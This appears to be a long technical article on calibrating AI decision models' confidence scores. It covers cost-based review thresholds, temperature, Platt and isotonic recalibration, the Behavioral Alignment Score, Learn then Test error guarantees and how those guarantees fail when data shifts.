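The first violation is about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. Jev gave probabilities for 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, and in 19% of them the two probabilities summed to a value more than 0.1 away from one. In 31 pairs, both probabilities were above one half, so a program that treats such a probability as "yes" would accept both the statement and its negation.

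Most of the conflict is in the uncertain cases. The pair missed by an average of 0.142 where Jev's probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, and by 0.018 where it was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A support desk that acts only on very confident answers would therefore see little of the problem.

Jev also did better than Qwen3.8-27B, the language model in the comparison. Qwen's token probabilities missed by 0.293, and it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities as text, they missed by 0.122. Li and colleagues didn't test ordinary rephrasings that keep the logic the same, so some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording in general.

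A calibration test on choice questions can't detect the excess in the table's second row, because the software forces those probabilities to sum to one. A program that asks separate yes/no questions will still have the excess. If a desk with three teams asked about each team separately and had the same excess as in this test, its probabilities for 1,000 tickets would add up to about 1,140. The desk can check for this by adding up the probabilities for its own messages, which don't need labels. Li and colleagues recommend a choice question when exactly one option applies, and advise against mixing probabilities from different kinds of question in one rule.

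Brom also cites a study by Joy in which Jev and an English version of Laya contradicted themselves when a decision was split into smaller ones. Splitting would cause another problem even if every answer were calibrated and none conflicted.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to run 1,000 scripts, and the decision model is given their names but not their contents. A hundred of the scripts would wipe the company's live database, and the other 900 are harmless. The program sends the model three questions about each script: does it delete data, does it affect the live system, and is the change irreversible? The correct answers are all "yes" for the dangerous scripts and all "no" for the rest. The names don't show which scripts are dangerous, so a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 on every question.

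The programmers want to block any script that has more than a 1% chance of meeting all three conditions. They multiply the answers and get 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, so the program runs every script. They expect one disaster per thousand scripts but get a hundred, because the conditions aren't independent. The script's unknown contents determine all three.

The chance that several conditions all hold cannot exceed the smallest of their separate probabilities. In this case the smallest is 0.10, which happens to be correct, and a cautious program could use it. If the programmers ask one combined question instead, they still need to check the answer against the separate probabilities. In 8.4% of the checks in Li and colleagues' test, Jev gave a narrower statement a probability more than 0.05 higher than that of a broader statement that follows from it.

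A program can also go wrong by treating the probabilities from one choice question as independent scores for each option. Munot asked which of two tennis players, Chanda Rubin and Maria Sharapova, was older, and told the models to choose every passage that supported the answer. One passage gave Rubin's date of birth and another gave Sharapova's, so the answer required both. Jev gave them 0.93 and 0.07. The probabilities must sum to one, but an even split was possible.

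Across the three datasets, the average gap between the highest and lowest correct option was 55 to 74 percentage points. Even with the best threshold for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, programs would have picked exactly the right set of options in only 34% to 64% of cases. Those thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in an example from TypeSafe's documentation. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option did worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

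### Missing knowledge

Calibration tests mostly use questions that a model can answer from the text in the request or from common knowledge. Brom cites an audit by Shankaranarayana and colleagues, which found that good calibration on such familiar tasks does not reveal the gaps in a decision model's knowledge. A test measures confidence only on the facts it covers, and a gap in the model's training may be elsewhere.

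*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a task in which three models had to decide whether an answer to a user's question contained false claims. They had no reference text and were told to use their own knowledge. All three had high average confidence but agreed poorly with the correct labels. Tang and Zheng likewise conclude that confidence is less informative when a judge has no reference to compare with. A support desk that wants to know whether a reply describes the premium plan correctly should therefore include the plan's terms in the request.

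A model's measured calibration can depend on whether the test includes cases where the right answer is missing from the options. On the human-rights cases in Munot's study, the three models had calibration errors of only 1 to 3 percentage points when the state had violated exactly one of the ten listed articles. When it had violated none of them, every article the models chose was wrong, but their average confidence in their choices was between 0.83 and 0.87.

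When "none of the above" was added as the only correct answer, the models usually did not choose it. Jev chose it in 37% of these cases, OpenAI's service in 17% and d1 in 7%. When Munot made the mismatch obvious by filling the lists with options taken at random from other questions, the models chose "none of the above" in at least 93% of their answers. A developer who tests an "other" option only on absurd messages could therefore easily overestimate how well it will work on plausible ones.

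OpenAI's service can also refuse to answer, and it refused 46% of the lists of random options, with and without "none of the above" combined. A program that handles refusals separately can use them as a warning, but the service gives no reason for them and also refused some lists that contained a correct option.

Irrelevant or hostile text in a request, typing mistakes, unfamiliar languages and changes in incoming messages over time can also produce confident errors.

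Finally, the request itself may contain wrong information. Many programs save time by sending the model a stored summary of a customer or task instead of the full record. If a customer cancelled the premium plan this morning but the summary dates from last night, the summary supports the answer "premium" and gives the model no reason for low confidence. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) found that Jev followed such summaries even when they were out of date. Its confidence separated its own errors from its correct answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROC was only 0.53 for errors caused by an outdated summary. A rule that passes low-confidence cases to a person would catch those errors little more often than picking cases at random. In the example above, the program could catch the error without asking a model by comparing the summary's date with that of the customer's latest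 record.

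## Choosing when to act: costs, thresholds and recalibration

A confidence cut-off cannot catch errors made with high confidence. For other errors, a company can calculate the cut-off from the cost of an error and the cost of having a person check.

### The cost rule

Suppose a company uses a decision model to approve supplier invoices. A wrong approval costs $90 on average. A clerk needs six minutes to check an invoice, which costs $4 at $40 an hour. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, also calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay.

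If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it without review costs (1 − p) × $90 on average. Review costs $4 whether the answer is right or wrong. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × 90 < 4, which means p > 1 − 4/90 ≈ 0.956.

In general the threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that only this threshold minimizes expected cost. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) applies the idea to decision models under an older name, Chow's reject rule. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to L, so the support desk's cut-off of 0.75 makes sense if a misrouted ticket costs four times as much as having someone read it.

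This version assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If a share r of the answers are still wrong after review, the threshold falls to 1 − r − c/L, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows. If clerks leave 3% of invoices wrong, the company should act at 0.926 instead of 0.956. The formula still ignores delays in the review queue and the possibility that clerks miss the same errors as the model.

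Many companies instead set an accuracy target, such as "95% of automatic answers must be right". This can lead to different decisions because the target applies to an average. Suppose the model is right on 99% of one group of 1,000 invoices and on 60% of another group of 100. Approving all 1,100 gives an accuracy of 95.5%, which meets the target. But approving an invoice in the smaller group costs $36 in expected errors, while checking it would cost $4, so approving all 100 wastes $3,200. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one method reached 95% accuracy on 62% of the workload with a threshold of only 0.53. If its scores are calibrated, the answers just above that threshold are right little more than half the time.

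### When miscalibration costs money

Suppose the model returns 0.96 for 10,000 invoices, but only 90% of those answers are right. Since 0.96 is above 0.956, the program approves all of them. Each approval costs $9 on average, while a check would have cost $4, so the company loses an extra $50,000.

The loss arises because the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the model had returned 0.94 for the same invoices, clerks would have checked them all, and the error of four points would have cost nothing. Underconfidence can also be expensive. If the model returns 0.94 when the true probability is 0.99, the company pays $4 to avoid an expected loss of $0.90, which wastes $31,000 over 10,000 invoices. But underconfidence can waste at most the $4 review on any one invoice, whereas overconfidence can waste up to $86.

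Copying a threshold from one task to another is risky for the same reason. *Beveridge* (2026) describes a family of open decision models. On one test, the largest model gave only 14.0% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, and 97.1% of those were right. On customer-support questions, another model in the family gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence above 0.8, with an accuracy of 88.3%. A programmer who used a threshold of 0.8 in both settings would review most answers in the first and almost none in the second, where the error rate among automatic answers would be about four times as high.

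Miscalibration does no harm if a program uses only the order of the confidences and its programmers have fitted the cut-off to their own labels. The support desk can fit its cut-off to its hundred checked tickets by adding up what each possible cut-off would have cost, at $16 per error and $4 per review, and choosing the cheapest.

| File automatically at | Tickets filed | Wrong queue | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
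|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and above | 100 | 23 | $368 | $0 | $368 |
| 0.80 and above | 80 | 12 | $192 | $80 | $272 |
| 0.95 and above | 50 | 3 | $48 | $200 | $248 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | $0 | $400 | $400 |

The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.75 for these prices, so the desk would file the tickets scored 0.80. The table shows that reviewing them is cheaper, because the model is right on only 70% of them. The programmers don't need to know that accuracy to find the best cut-off. If the model had returned 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 for the three groups instead, the same search would have picked out the same tickets.

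The $24 difference between the two cheapest cut-offs depends on only nine errors in a group of 30. A fitted threshold also tends to perform better on the labelled cases used to choose it than on new ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, one method's threshold, chosen to give 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on held-out cases, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%. The desk should check its chosen cut-off on tickets it did not use to choose it.

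Recalibrating a model's probabilities before setting a threshold may add nothing. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compared thresholds fitted to a model's original scores with thresholds fitted to recalibrated ones. When both approaches could use the same labels, thresholds fitted to the original scores gave the lower average loss in 23 of 24 settings.

Calibrated probabilities become valuable when costs vary from case to case. An error might cost $20 on one invoice and $900 on another. If a review costs $4, the thresholds for acting without one are 0.80 and 0.996, so no single fitted cut-off is right for both. A company with calibrated probabilities can apply the cost rule to each invoice separately and change the costs without refitting.

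### Why a default of 0.50 can fail

Decision APIs usually answer "yes" when its probability is above 0.50. With calibrated probabilities, that is the cheapest cut-off only if the two possible mistakes cost the same. Suppose a program flags logs that may contain a failed booking. A false alarm wastes $4 of an engineer's time, and a missed failure costs $36. If p is the probability that a log contains a failed booking, flagging it is worthwhile when p × 36 is greater than (1 − p) × 4, or when p is above 0.10.

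Saha and Husain had noticed people using a threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. In their comparison of six decision models on the 100 apartment-leasing logs, they measured precision, the share of flagged logs that contain a failure, and recall, the share of failures that the model flags. For automated alerts, they wanted both to be at least 80%. OpenAI's service, which separated the failures best, could meet both minimums at some threshold, as could Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra. Jev, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not meet both at any threshold.

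They then tuned each model's threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Replacing the default threshold with the tuned one helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped the three models that qualified. The two were still not good enough, because a threshold can't separate logs to which a model gives similar scores.

Saha and Husain recommend choosing the threshold by cross-validation. The developer splits the logs into five parts, chooses a threshold on four, measures it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. This can be done with saved scores, so it needs no new calls to the model. The results are still rough with 100 logs. If 20 contain failures, each part has four, so missing one more failure lowers a part's recall by 25 points.

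A few labels can help a lot in setting a threshold. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the study of misaligned behaviour by Guo and colleagues, tested Jev on 31 benchmarks. The median F1 was 0.706 at a threshold of 0.50, 0.793 with a threshold fitted on ten labelled examples, and 0.822 with a cross-validated one. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks with rule-based labels, where Jev ranked the cases well but gave them low scores. Trying to correct for each benchmark's base rate without labels gave worse results than leaving the threshold at 0.50.

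With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can never be above 0.50. A low tuned threshold therefore doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated, but one well above 0.50 is stronger evidence that its probabilities are too high. Deußer and colleagues tuned Jev's thresholds on 1,000 examples per dataset. For jailbreaks (attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules), the best threshold was 0.85, and using it raised F1 from 0.717 to 0.833. For finding void clauses in German contracts, tuning didn't help because 0.50 was already the best threshold. Jev's F1 was low on this task because its scores separated void clauses from valid ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.784.

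### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled examples to make a model's probabilities more accurate. Of the three usual methods, those that can correct more kinds of error need more labels.

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature T from the softmax formula. The developer tries different values on labelled examples and keeps the one that gives the lowest average logarithmic score. If an API returns only probabilities, the developer can use their logarithms in place of the model's scores. For a yes/no question, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. A temperature of 1.45 would change the invoice model's 0.96 to 0.90 and an answer of 0.04 to 0.10. An answer of 0.50 stays the same at any temperature.

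Temperature scaling therefore can't help the second of the two shops described earlier, where the model gives vague messages a 0.50 probability of being refund requests and the true figure is 0.25. Platt scaling can, because it fits a shift as well as a slope:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

With a = −1.10 and b = 1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.25, while 0.99 falls only to 0.97. Rafe and Das point out that temperature scaling is the special case in which a is zero. They used Platt scaling and isotonic regression to correct Jev's probabilities for the Texas crash reports.

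Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the stated confidence rises. The software groups the labelled answers by stated confidence and computes how often each group was right. If a group was right less often than the one below it, the software merges the two and gives them the same new probability. For the support desk's hundred tickets, no groups need merging, so 0.60 becomes 0.45, 0.80 becomes 0.70 and 0.95 becomes 0.94.

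*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels each method needed for the open model Laya, fitting each correction separately for every combination of question type and number of options.

| Method | What it fits | Labels per question type to cut the error by 35% | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | 10 | Yes-probabilities that are all too high or all too low |
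| Platt scaling | A slope and a shift | 20 | Irregular errors that change along the scale |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing steps | 80 | Wrong order, and it can add ties |

With ten labels per question type, temperature scaling had an average calibration error of 0.089, close to the 0.078 it reached with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels and reached 0.046 at 320. A developer with only a few dozen labels should therefore start with temperature scaling, and one with hundreds should also try Platt scaling.

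Ties matter because a threshold has to accept or reject all answers with the same confidence. The five general language models tested in *Beveridge* gave their highest confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. For each model, fewer than 95% of those answers were right, so none of the five could automate any decisions at a 95% accuracy target. At the same target, Jev could automate 59% of the decisions and the largest Beveridge model 76%.

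When groups share one correction, none of the three methods can fix opposite errors in them, a limit Rastogi notes for temperatures. In the earlier example of English and Portuguese tickets, the errors cancel out in the pooled labels, so the correction changes neither group. The desk would have to fit each language separately, which takes more labels.

A correction may also stop working when the cases change. When Iqbal and colleagues varied the class frequencies in their tests, calibration error rose more with a fitted temperature than with raw probabilities in 31 of 35 model-dataset combinations. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, temperature scaling raised the overall score of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 10.0 points but lowered Jev's score.

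A temperature that comes with a model can be badly wrong too. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested a decision model whose software applied a temperature of 0.5, which makes the answers more confident. On 270 questions with twelve options, its accuracy was 72.2% and its average confidence 94.7%. The calibration error was 22.5 percentage points with the built-in temperature and 16.4 with none. A temperature of about 2.2 would have reduced the error to 4.6 points, but that temperature was picked in hindsight as the best for the same questions.

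With enough labels, a company can train its own model instead. Iqbal and colleagues found that, on a dataset of assistant requests with 150 categories, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters overtook Jev with at most 14 to 17 examples per category. That is over 2,000 labels, many times what fitting a temperature requires, but training can also improve the model's accuracy.

### A test on 1,232 banking messages

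Samira Islam, a data engineer at the consultancy Verne, tried much of this advice on Jev. For *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), she took the messages from Banking77, a public dataset, and had Jev choose the reason for each message from 77 options. The run cost $0.094.

Jev's accuracy was 79.5% and its average confidence was 88.1%. The difference of 8.6 percentage points equals its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.086. The two can match only if underconfidence in some parts of the scale offsets almost none of the overconfidence in others, so Jev was overconfident across almost the whole scale, though by very different amounts. It gave 41% of the messages a confidence of 1.0 and was right on 97.5% of those. When its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time.

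A temperature can reduce consistent overconfidence. Islam fitted one on 50 labels, fewer than one per category, and tested it on held-out messages. The median ECE over repeated random splits fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it fell to 0.058, so the extra 350 labels made almost no difference. Lowering it much further would probably take a more flexible method.

At a target of 95% accuracy, Islam found that about 58% to 60% of the messages could skip human review. The cost rule can give a different answer here too. The 41% of messages at 1.0 are right more often than the target requires, so the other 17% to 19% can be right only about 89% of the time and the group as a whole will still meet it. If the bank had the invoice company's prices, each message at 1.0 would cost $2.25 in expected errors and each of the others nearly $10, compared with $4 for a review, so the bank should automate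 only the 41%.

Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages (about 76), which account for about 30% of its errors. Falling back on Jev's second choice can't correct these errors, and temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0 unchanged. Even one such message makes the logarithmic score infinite, so the developer has to replace the zeros with a small positive number before using that score to fit a temperature. A person could still correct these errors, but only if Jev's confidence in the wrong option is low enough for the program to send the message for review.

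The zeros may come from rounding. With 77 options sharing the probability, many will get less than 0.005, which rounds to 0 at two decimals. Tang and Zheng cite a study that found no zeros in 2.4 million of Jev's answers, but a sample response in Parikh's post gives one of three levels a probability of 0, so developers should check for zeros on their own type of question.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

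A company that knows its costs can compare models by adding them up, as in the support desk's table. A benchmark's publisher doesn't know its readers' costs. For this situation, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the value of a model's confidence across users with all possible thresholds.

A user with threshold t acts on an answer if its confidence is at least t. Acting on a right answer earns one point, acting on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and not acting scores zero. At the invoice company's threshold of 0.956, acting on a wrong answer loses 21.5 points. This matches the company's costs, since a correct automatic approval saves a $4 review and a wrong one costs $86 more than a review, which is 21.5 times the saving.

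If an answer has confidence s, every user with a threshold up to s acts on it. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives a score of s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.50, −0.81 at 0.80 and −3.6 at 0.99. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s),

which is highest when s equals p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule. A model that always gets a confidence of zero scores 0, because nobody acts on its answers, and the maximum is 1.

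BAS and ECE can react very differently to the same change, as the support desk's hundred tickets show.

| Confidences | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| As returned | 0.065 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated to 0.94, 0.70 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.51 |
| As returned, but with one wrong answer at 0.9999 instead of 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.44 |

Recalibration reduces the ECE to zero but hardly changes BAS, because few users have thresholds between the old confidences and the new ones. Raising the confidence of a single wrong answer to near certainty leaves the ECE almost the same but lowers BAS by 0.06.

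Wu and colleagues found similar differences when they asked twelve language models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, to state their confidence in each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same ECE, 68.1% and 68.8%. Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral's model, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

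The logarithmic score also penalises near-certain errors, and it mostly agreed with BAS across the twelve models. The two scores treat underconfidence differently. A model that assigns 0.999 confidence to one right answer and one wrong answer has the same logarithmic score as a model that assigns 0.001 to both. The first model's BAS is −2.45, but the second's is about zero because a user who ignores good answers neither gains nor loses anything.

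This sensitivity to extreme errors is also a weakness. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, notes that a single failure with near-certain confidence can dominate the result. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999 to keep the score finite, and a wrong answer at that cap scores −8.2. With a cap of 0.999999, the same answer would score −12.8, so published values depend partly on the evaluator's choice of cap.

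Spreading the thresholds evenly is also a choice, and it gives half the weight to users who would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Wu and colleagues also offer versions that give more weight to cautious users. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version lowered GPT-4o's score from −5.06 to −13.61, but lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only from 0.45 to 0.33.

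BAS also shows that recalibration can achieve little when a model rarely knows the answer. Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to five models' confidences on SimpleQA. For GPT-oss-120B, 1,000 labels reduced the ECE from 64% to 6%, and 50 labels did about as well. But its BAS rose only from −0.66 to zero. The model was right on about one question in eight, so nearly all its confidences were low after the correction. A user with a high threshold would no longer act on its wrong answers, but would have almost no answers to act on.

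## Guaranteeing an error rate, and how guarantees fail when conditions change

Some companies can't choose a threshold by cost alone because they have promised someone an error rate. Suppose the invoice company has told its auditors that at least 95% of its automatic approvals are right. Clerks check the model's answers on 1,000 past invoices. The programmers then choose the lowest threshold above which at least 95% of the answers were right, because a lower threshold leaves the clerks less to read. Brom, who audited decision models in October 2026, calls this method the point rule. When the target was hard enough to matter, the rule usually missed it in 40% to 50% of trials.

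### Why a threshold that fits the sample fails

A sample can overstate accuracy by chance. If the true accuracy above some cut-off is 94% and 200 of the checked invoices fall above it, accuracy among those 200 will be 95% or higher about one time in three.

Searching for the best cut-off makes this worse. If the programmers tried ten cut-offs, each with an independent one-in-three chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 98% of the time. Real cut-offs share most of their invoices, so the effect is smaller, but the search still favours cut-offs that were lucky in the sample. The point rule also stops where the measured accuracy only just reaches the target. The true accuracy there is close to 95%, and about as likely to be below it as above.

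The same failure occurs outside text classification. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated a detector with 200 labelled cases and an error limit of 5%. In 49% to 73% of trials, the threshold that met the limit on the labelled cases produced an error rate above 5% afterwards.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested Jev, OpenAI's decision service and other models on six datasets. In the safety tasks, a program had to allow or block each message without asking a person, and the aim was to limit the share of harmful messages among those it allowed. When thresholds were fitted to a labelled sample, this share exceeded the limit in 51.7% of settings, and the average excess over all settings was 1.2 percentage points. When the program relied on the model's probabilities without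 any labels, the share exceeded the limit in only 42% of settings, but the average excess was 7.1 points and the worst was 73.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a method called Learn then Test that limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. The invoice company would use it like this:

1. Before looking at any labels, the programmers write down the candidate cut-offs in order, from strictest to loosest.
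2. For the first cut-off, they count the labelled invoices above it and the wrong answers among them.
3. From these counts, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. This is the error rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would turn up only 5% of the time.
4. If the bound is at most 5%, the cut-off passes and they test the next one. At the first failure they stop and use the last cut-off that passed. If none passed, clerks check every invoice.

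| Cut-off | Invoices above it | Wrong | Error rate in the sample | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 450 | 18 | 4.0% | 5.9% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.85 | 550 | 27 | 4.9% | 6.7% | Not tested |

The point rule would choose 0.85 and approve 550 of the 1,000 invoices automatically. Learn then Test chooses 0.95 and approves 300.

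The fixed order keeps the search from invalidating the guarantee. Suppose the true error rate is above 5% at several of the cut-offs. The company can end up with one of these only if the first of them in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many others follow. Without a fixed order, the programmers would have to make every test stricter, for example by allowing each of twenty tests a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass instead of 5%.

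Testing in order can stop at the first step if the strictest cut-off accepts very few cases. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care. With an error limit of 5%, testing in order would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs, because the strictest cut-off suppressed no alarms and so gave no evidence. Brom's version skips any cut-off that accepts too few cases to pass even with no errors.

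The calculation also assumes that the labelled cases are independent. A hundred nearly identical invoices from one supplier are much weaker evidence than a hundred from different suppliers. *ThinkJev* (2026) therefore counts related cases, such as variants of one template, as a single case.

### How many labels a promise needs

If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of getting n answers right in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59. So the company needs at least 59 labelled decisions without an error to claim 95% accuracy with 95% confidence. If one of the decisions is wrong, it needs 93 in total. To claim 99% accuracy with the same confidence, it needs 299 without an error.

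All 59 invoices must be above the cut-off. If only 40% of invoices are, the clerks must check about 150 to get 59. Even a model that is right 97% of the time will often fail, because it gets 59 in a row right only about one time in six.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labels give an 80% chance of passing. To promise 90% accuracy for a model that is in fact 95% accurate, a company needs 179 labelled decisions above the cut-off. If it wants a separate promise for each of fifty groups, such as the different tools an AI agent can use, it needs 450 per group. If the model's true accuracy is 91%, it needs 13,407 per group. The number of groups therefore matters much less than the margin between true and promised accuracy, and a company can do far less labelling if it promises slightly less than it expects to achieve.

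### Brom's audit of 190 promises

Brom tested Jev and several versions of the open model Laya, mostly on MASSIVE, a public set of requests to a digital assistant. Each request had five possible answers. For each test, Brom treated a fixed set of labelled requests as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, used each sample to choose a threshold and checked that threshold's accuracy on the full set. A rule failed to meet the guarantee if accuracy was too low for clearly more than 5% of the thresholds chosen this way.

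The point rule failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 such evaluations, while Learn then Test met it in all of them. Meeting the guarantee reduced automation somewhat, and the reduction was largest for the weakest models.

| Model | Evaluations | Samples with a broken promise: point rule | Learn then Test | Automatic decisions per 1,000: point rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
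| Jev | 18 | 29% | 1.2% | 659 | 478 |
| Laya, as released | 82 | 48% | 1.0% | 277 | 89 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 90 | 32% | 1.7% | 737 | 652 |

When no threshold passes on a sample, the program decides nothing, so the sample counts as meeting the guarantee. The perfect record of Learn then Test is therefore partly due to cases where it automated very little.

Brom also tried a Bayesian rule that uses a similar bound but picks the lowest cut-off that passes, even if a higher one fails. It automated more decisions than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and never automated fewer. The rule has no guarantee, though it clearly exceeded the promised limit only once, with 5.5% of samples.

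### What the guarantee costs

Guaranteeing an error rate reduces automation more when the target is stricter. For Jev on Portuguese requests, Learn then Test automated 974 decisions per 1,000 at a target of 95%, compared with 993 under the point rule. At 99%, it automated 338 instead of 848. Jev's rounding makes the drop steeper because nearly three quarters of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 1.00. If a sample isn't enough to certify all of those answers together, no decisions can be automated.

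At the stricter target, Brom also counted how many extra reviews the Bayesian rule required, compared with the point rule, for each wrong action it avoided. It required about 14 for a fine-tuned Laya and 78 to 92 for Jev. At the invoice company's prices, an error costs as much as 22.5 reviews, so switching to the Bayesian rule would save money with Laya but not with Jev. The company might still accept a loss if breaking its promise to the auditors has consequences that those prices don't include.

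A certified threshold can also allow more automation than a threshold set directly from the model's probabilities. One of Messoudi and Mansar's tests required that at most 15% of the messages a program allowed be harmful. Using 0.15 as the threshold on Jev's probability of harm let through 68.7% of the harmless messages. Learn then Test found a looser threshold that let through 96.8% of them. Of all the messages allowed at that threshold, 12.8% were harmful, which was within the limit. With a limit of 5%, however, only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset could get a certificate.

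Two systems can be compared fairly only at the same coverage (the share of questions they answer), because error rates fall as a system answers less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. They also found that a model trained to say "I don't know" kept nearly the same coverage when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. If such a model exceeds a promised error rate, its owner has no threshold to raise and must add a separate confidence score.

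### Small models that write their confidence

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested whether a certificate is possible when the only measure of confidence is a number the model writes. Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. For each model, Shen used 200 labelled questions per set to choose a threshold.

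With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certificate.

| Model | Questions | Share answered automatically | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, none did. The written confidence values contained little information about which answers were wrong. The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, even when accuracy was close to chance, and the AUROC never exceeded 0.66. Recalibration corrected the average level of confidence but couldn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

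The small samples and a strict correction for trying many thresholds also contributed. Gemma3-12B got no certificate on ARC-Challenge, although it was right on 89.2% of the test questions and would have met the 20% error limit by answering all of them. Shen treats a missing certificate as useful information, a sign that the operator should leave the decisions to people. But a certificate can be missing either because the model is too weak or because nobody has labelled enough cases, and the operator should find out which before rejecting the model.

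When Shen applied five models' thresholds from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, all five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### What conformal methods add

Learn then Test is one of the techniques that grew out of conformal prediction. Basic conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. The developer records the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each labelled case, then finds the value that 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed, with a small correction for sample size. For a new ticket, the set contains every team whose probability is at least that value. The correct team will be in the set at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated.

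That guarantee applies to all tickets taken together, so it doesn't limit the error rate of a program that acts whenever the set contains a single team. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tickets get a single-team set and 90 of those sets are wrong, while 10 of the other 400 sets omit the correct team. The sets include the correct team for 90% of all tickets, as guaranteed, but the program is wrong on 15% of the tickets it acts on.

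Other conformal methods give different guarantees. When some errors are worse than others, conformal risk control can limit the average loss, such as the number of correct labels a system misses per document. Its guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance that the calibration sample used leads to a threshold that lets the loss exceed the limit. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, making it more cautious after errors.

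Sets can be useful where no threshold is good enough. Brom asked models to guess a fact-checker's rating of political claims, on a six-point scale, from the claim alone. No rule could certify any automatic decisions at 90% accuracy, and Jev was right on only 45% of its 20 most confident answers. Conformal sets contained the correct rating about 90% of the time, but they included around four of the six ratings. Asking only whether a claim was on the true or the false side of the scale helped more, and at least 95% of the 100 most confident answers were then right.

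These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration sample. Statisticians call the precise assumption exchangeability, which means that if the calibration and future cases were shuffled together, nothing about them would show which were which. Some conformal methods loosen this assumption, but they require either information about how the inputs have changed or prompt access to the correct answers.

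### When new cases differ from the sample

A small change in the data can break a guarantee. Brom collected new answers on about 3,000 Portuguese and 3,000 English requests from parts of MASSIVE that the original samples hadn't included. Thresholds from the original samples still met their guarantees in four of six cases. In the other two, even Learn then Test failed. One failure was slight, with 6.1% of samples falling short of a guarantee of 95%. In the other, 30% of samples fell short of a guarantee of 99% after the accuracy of a fine-tuned Laya dropped from 97.5% to 96.5%. A likely reason is that the original test set contained near copies of the model's training examples.

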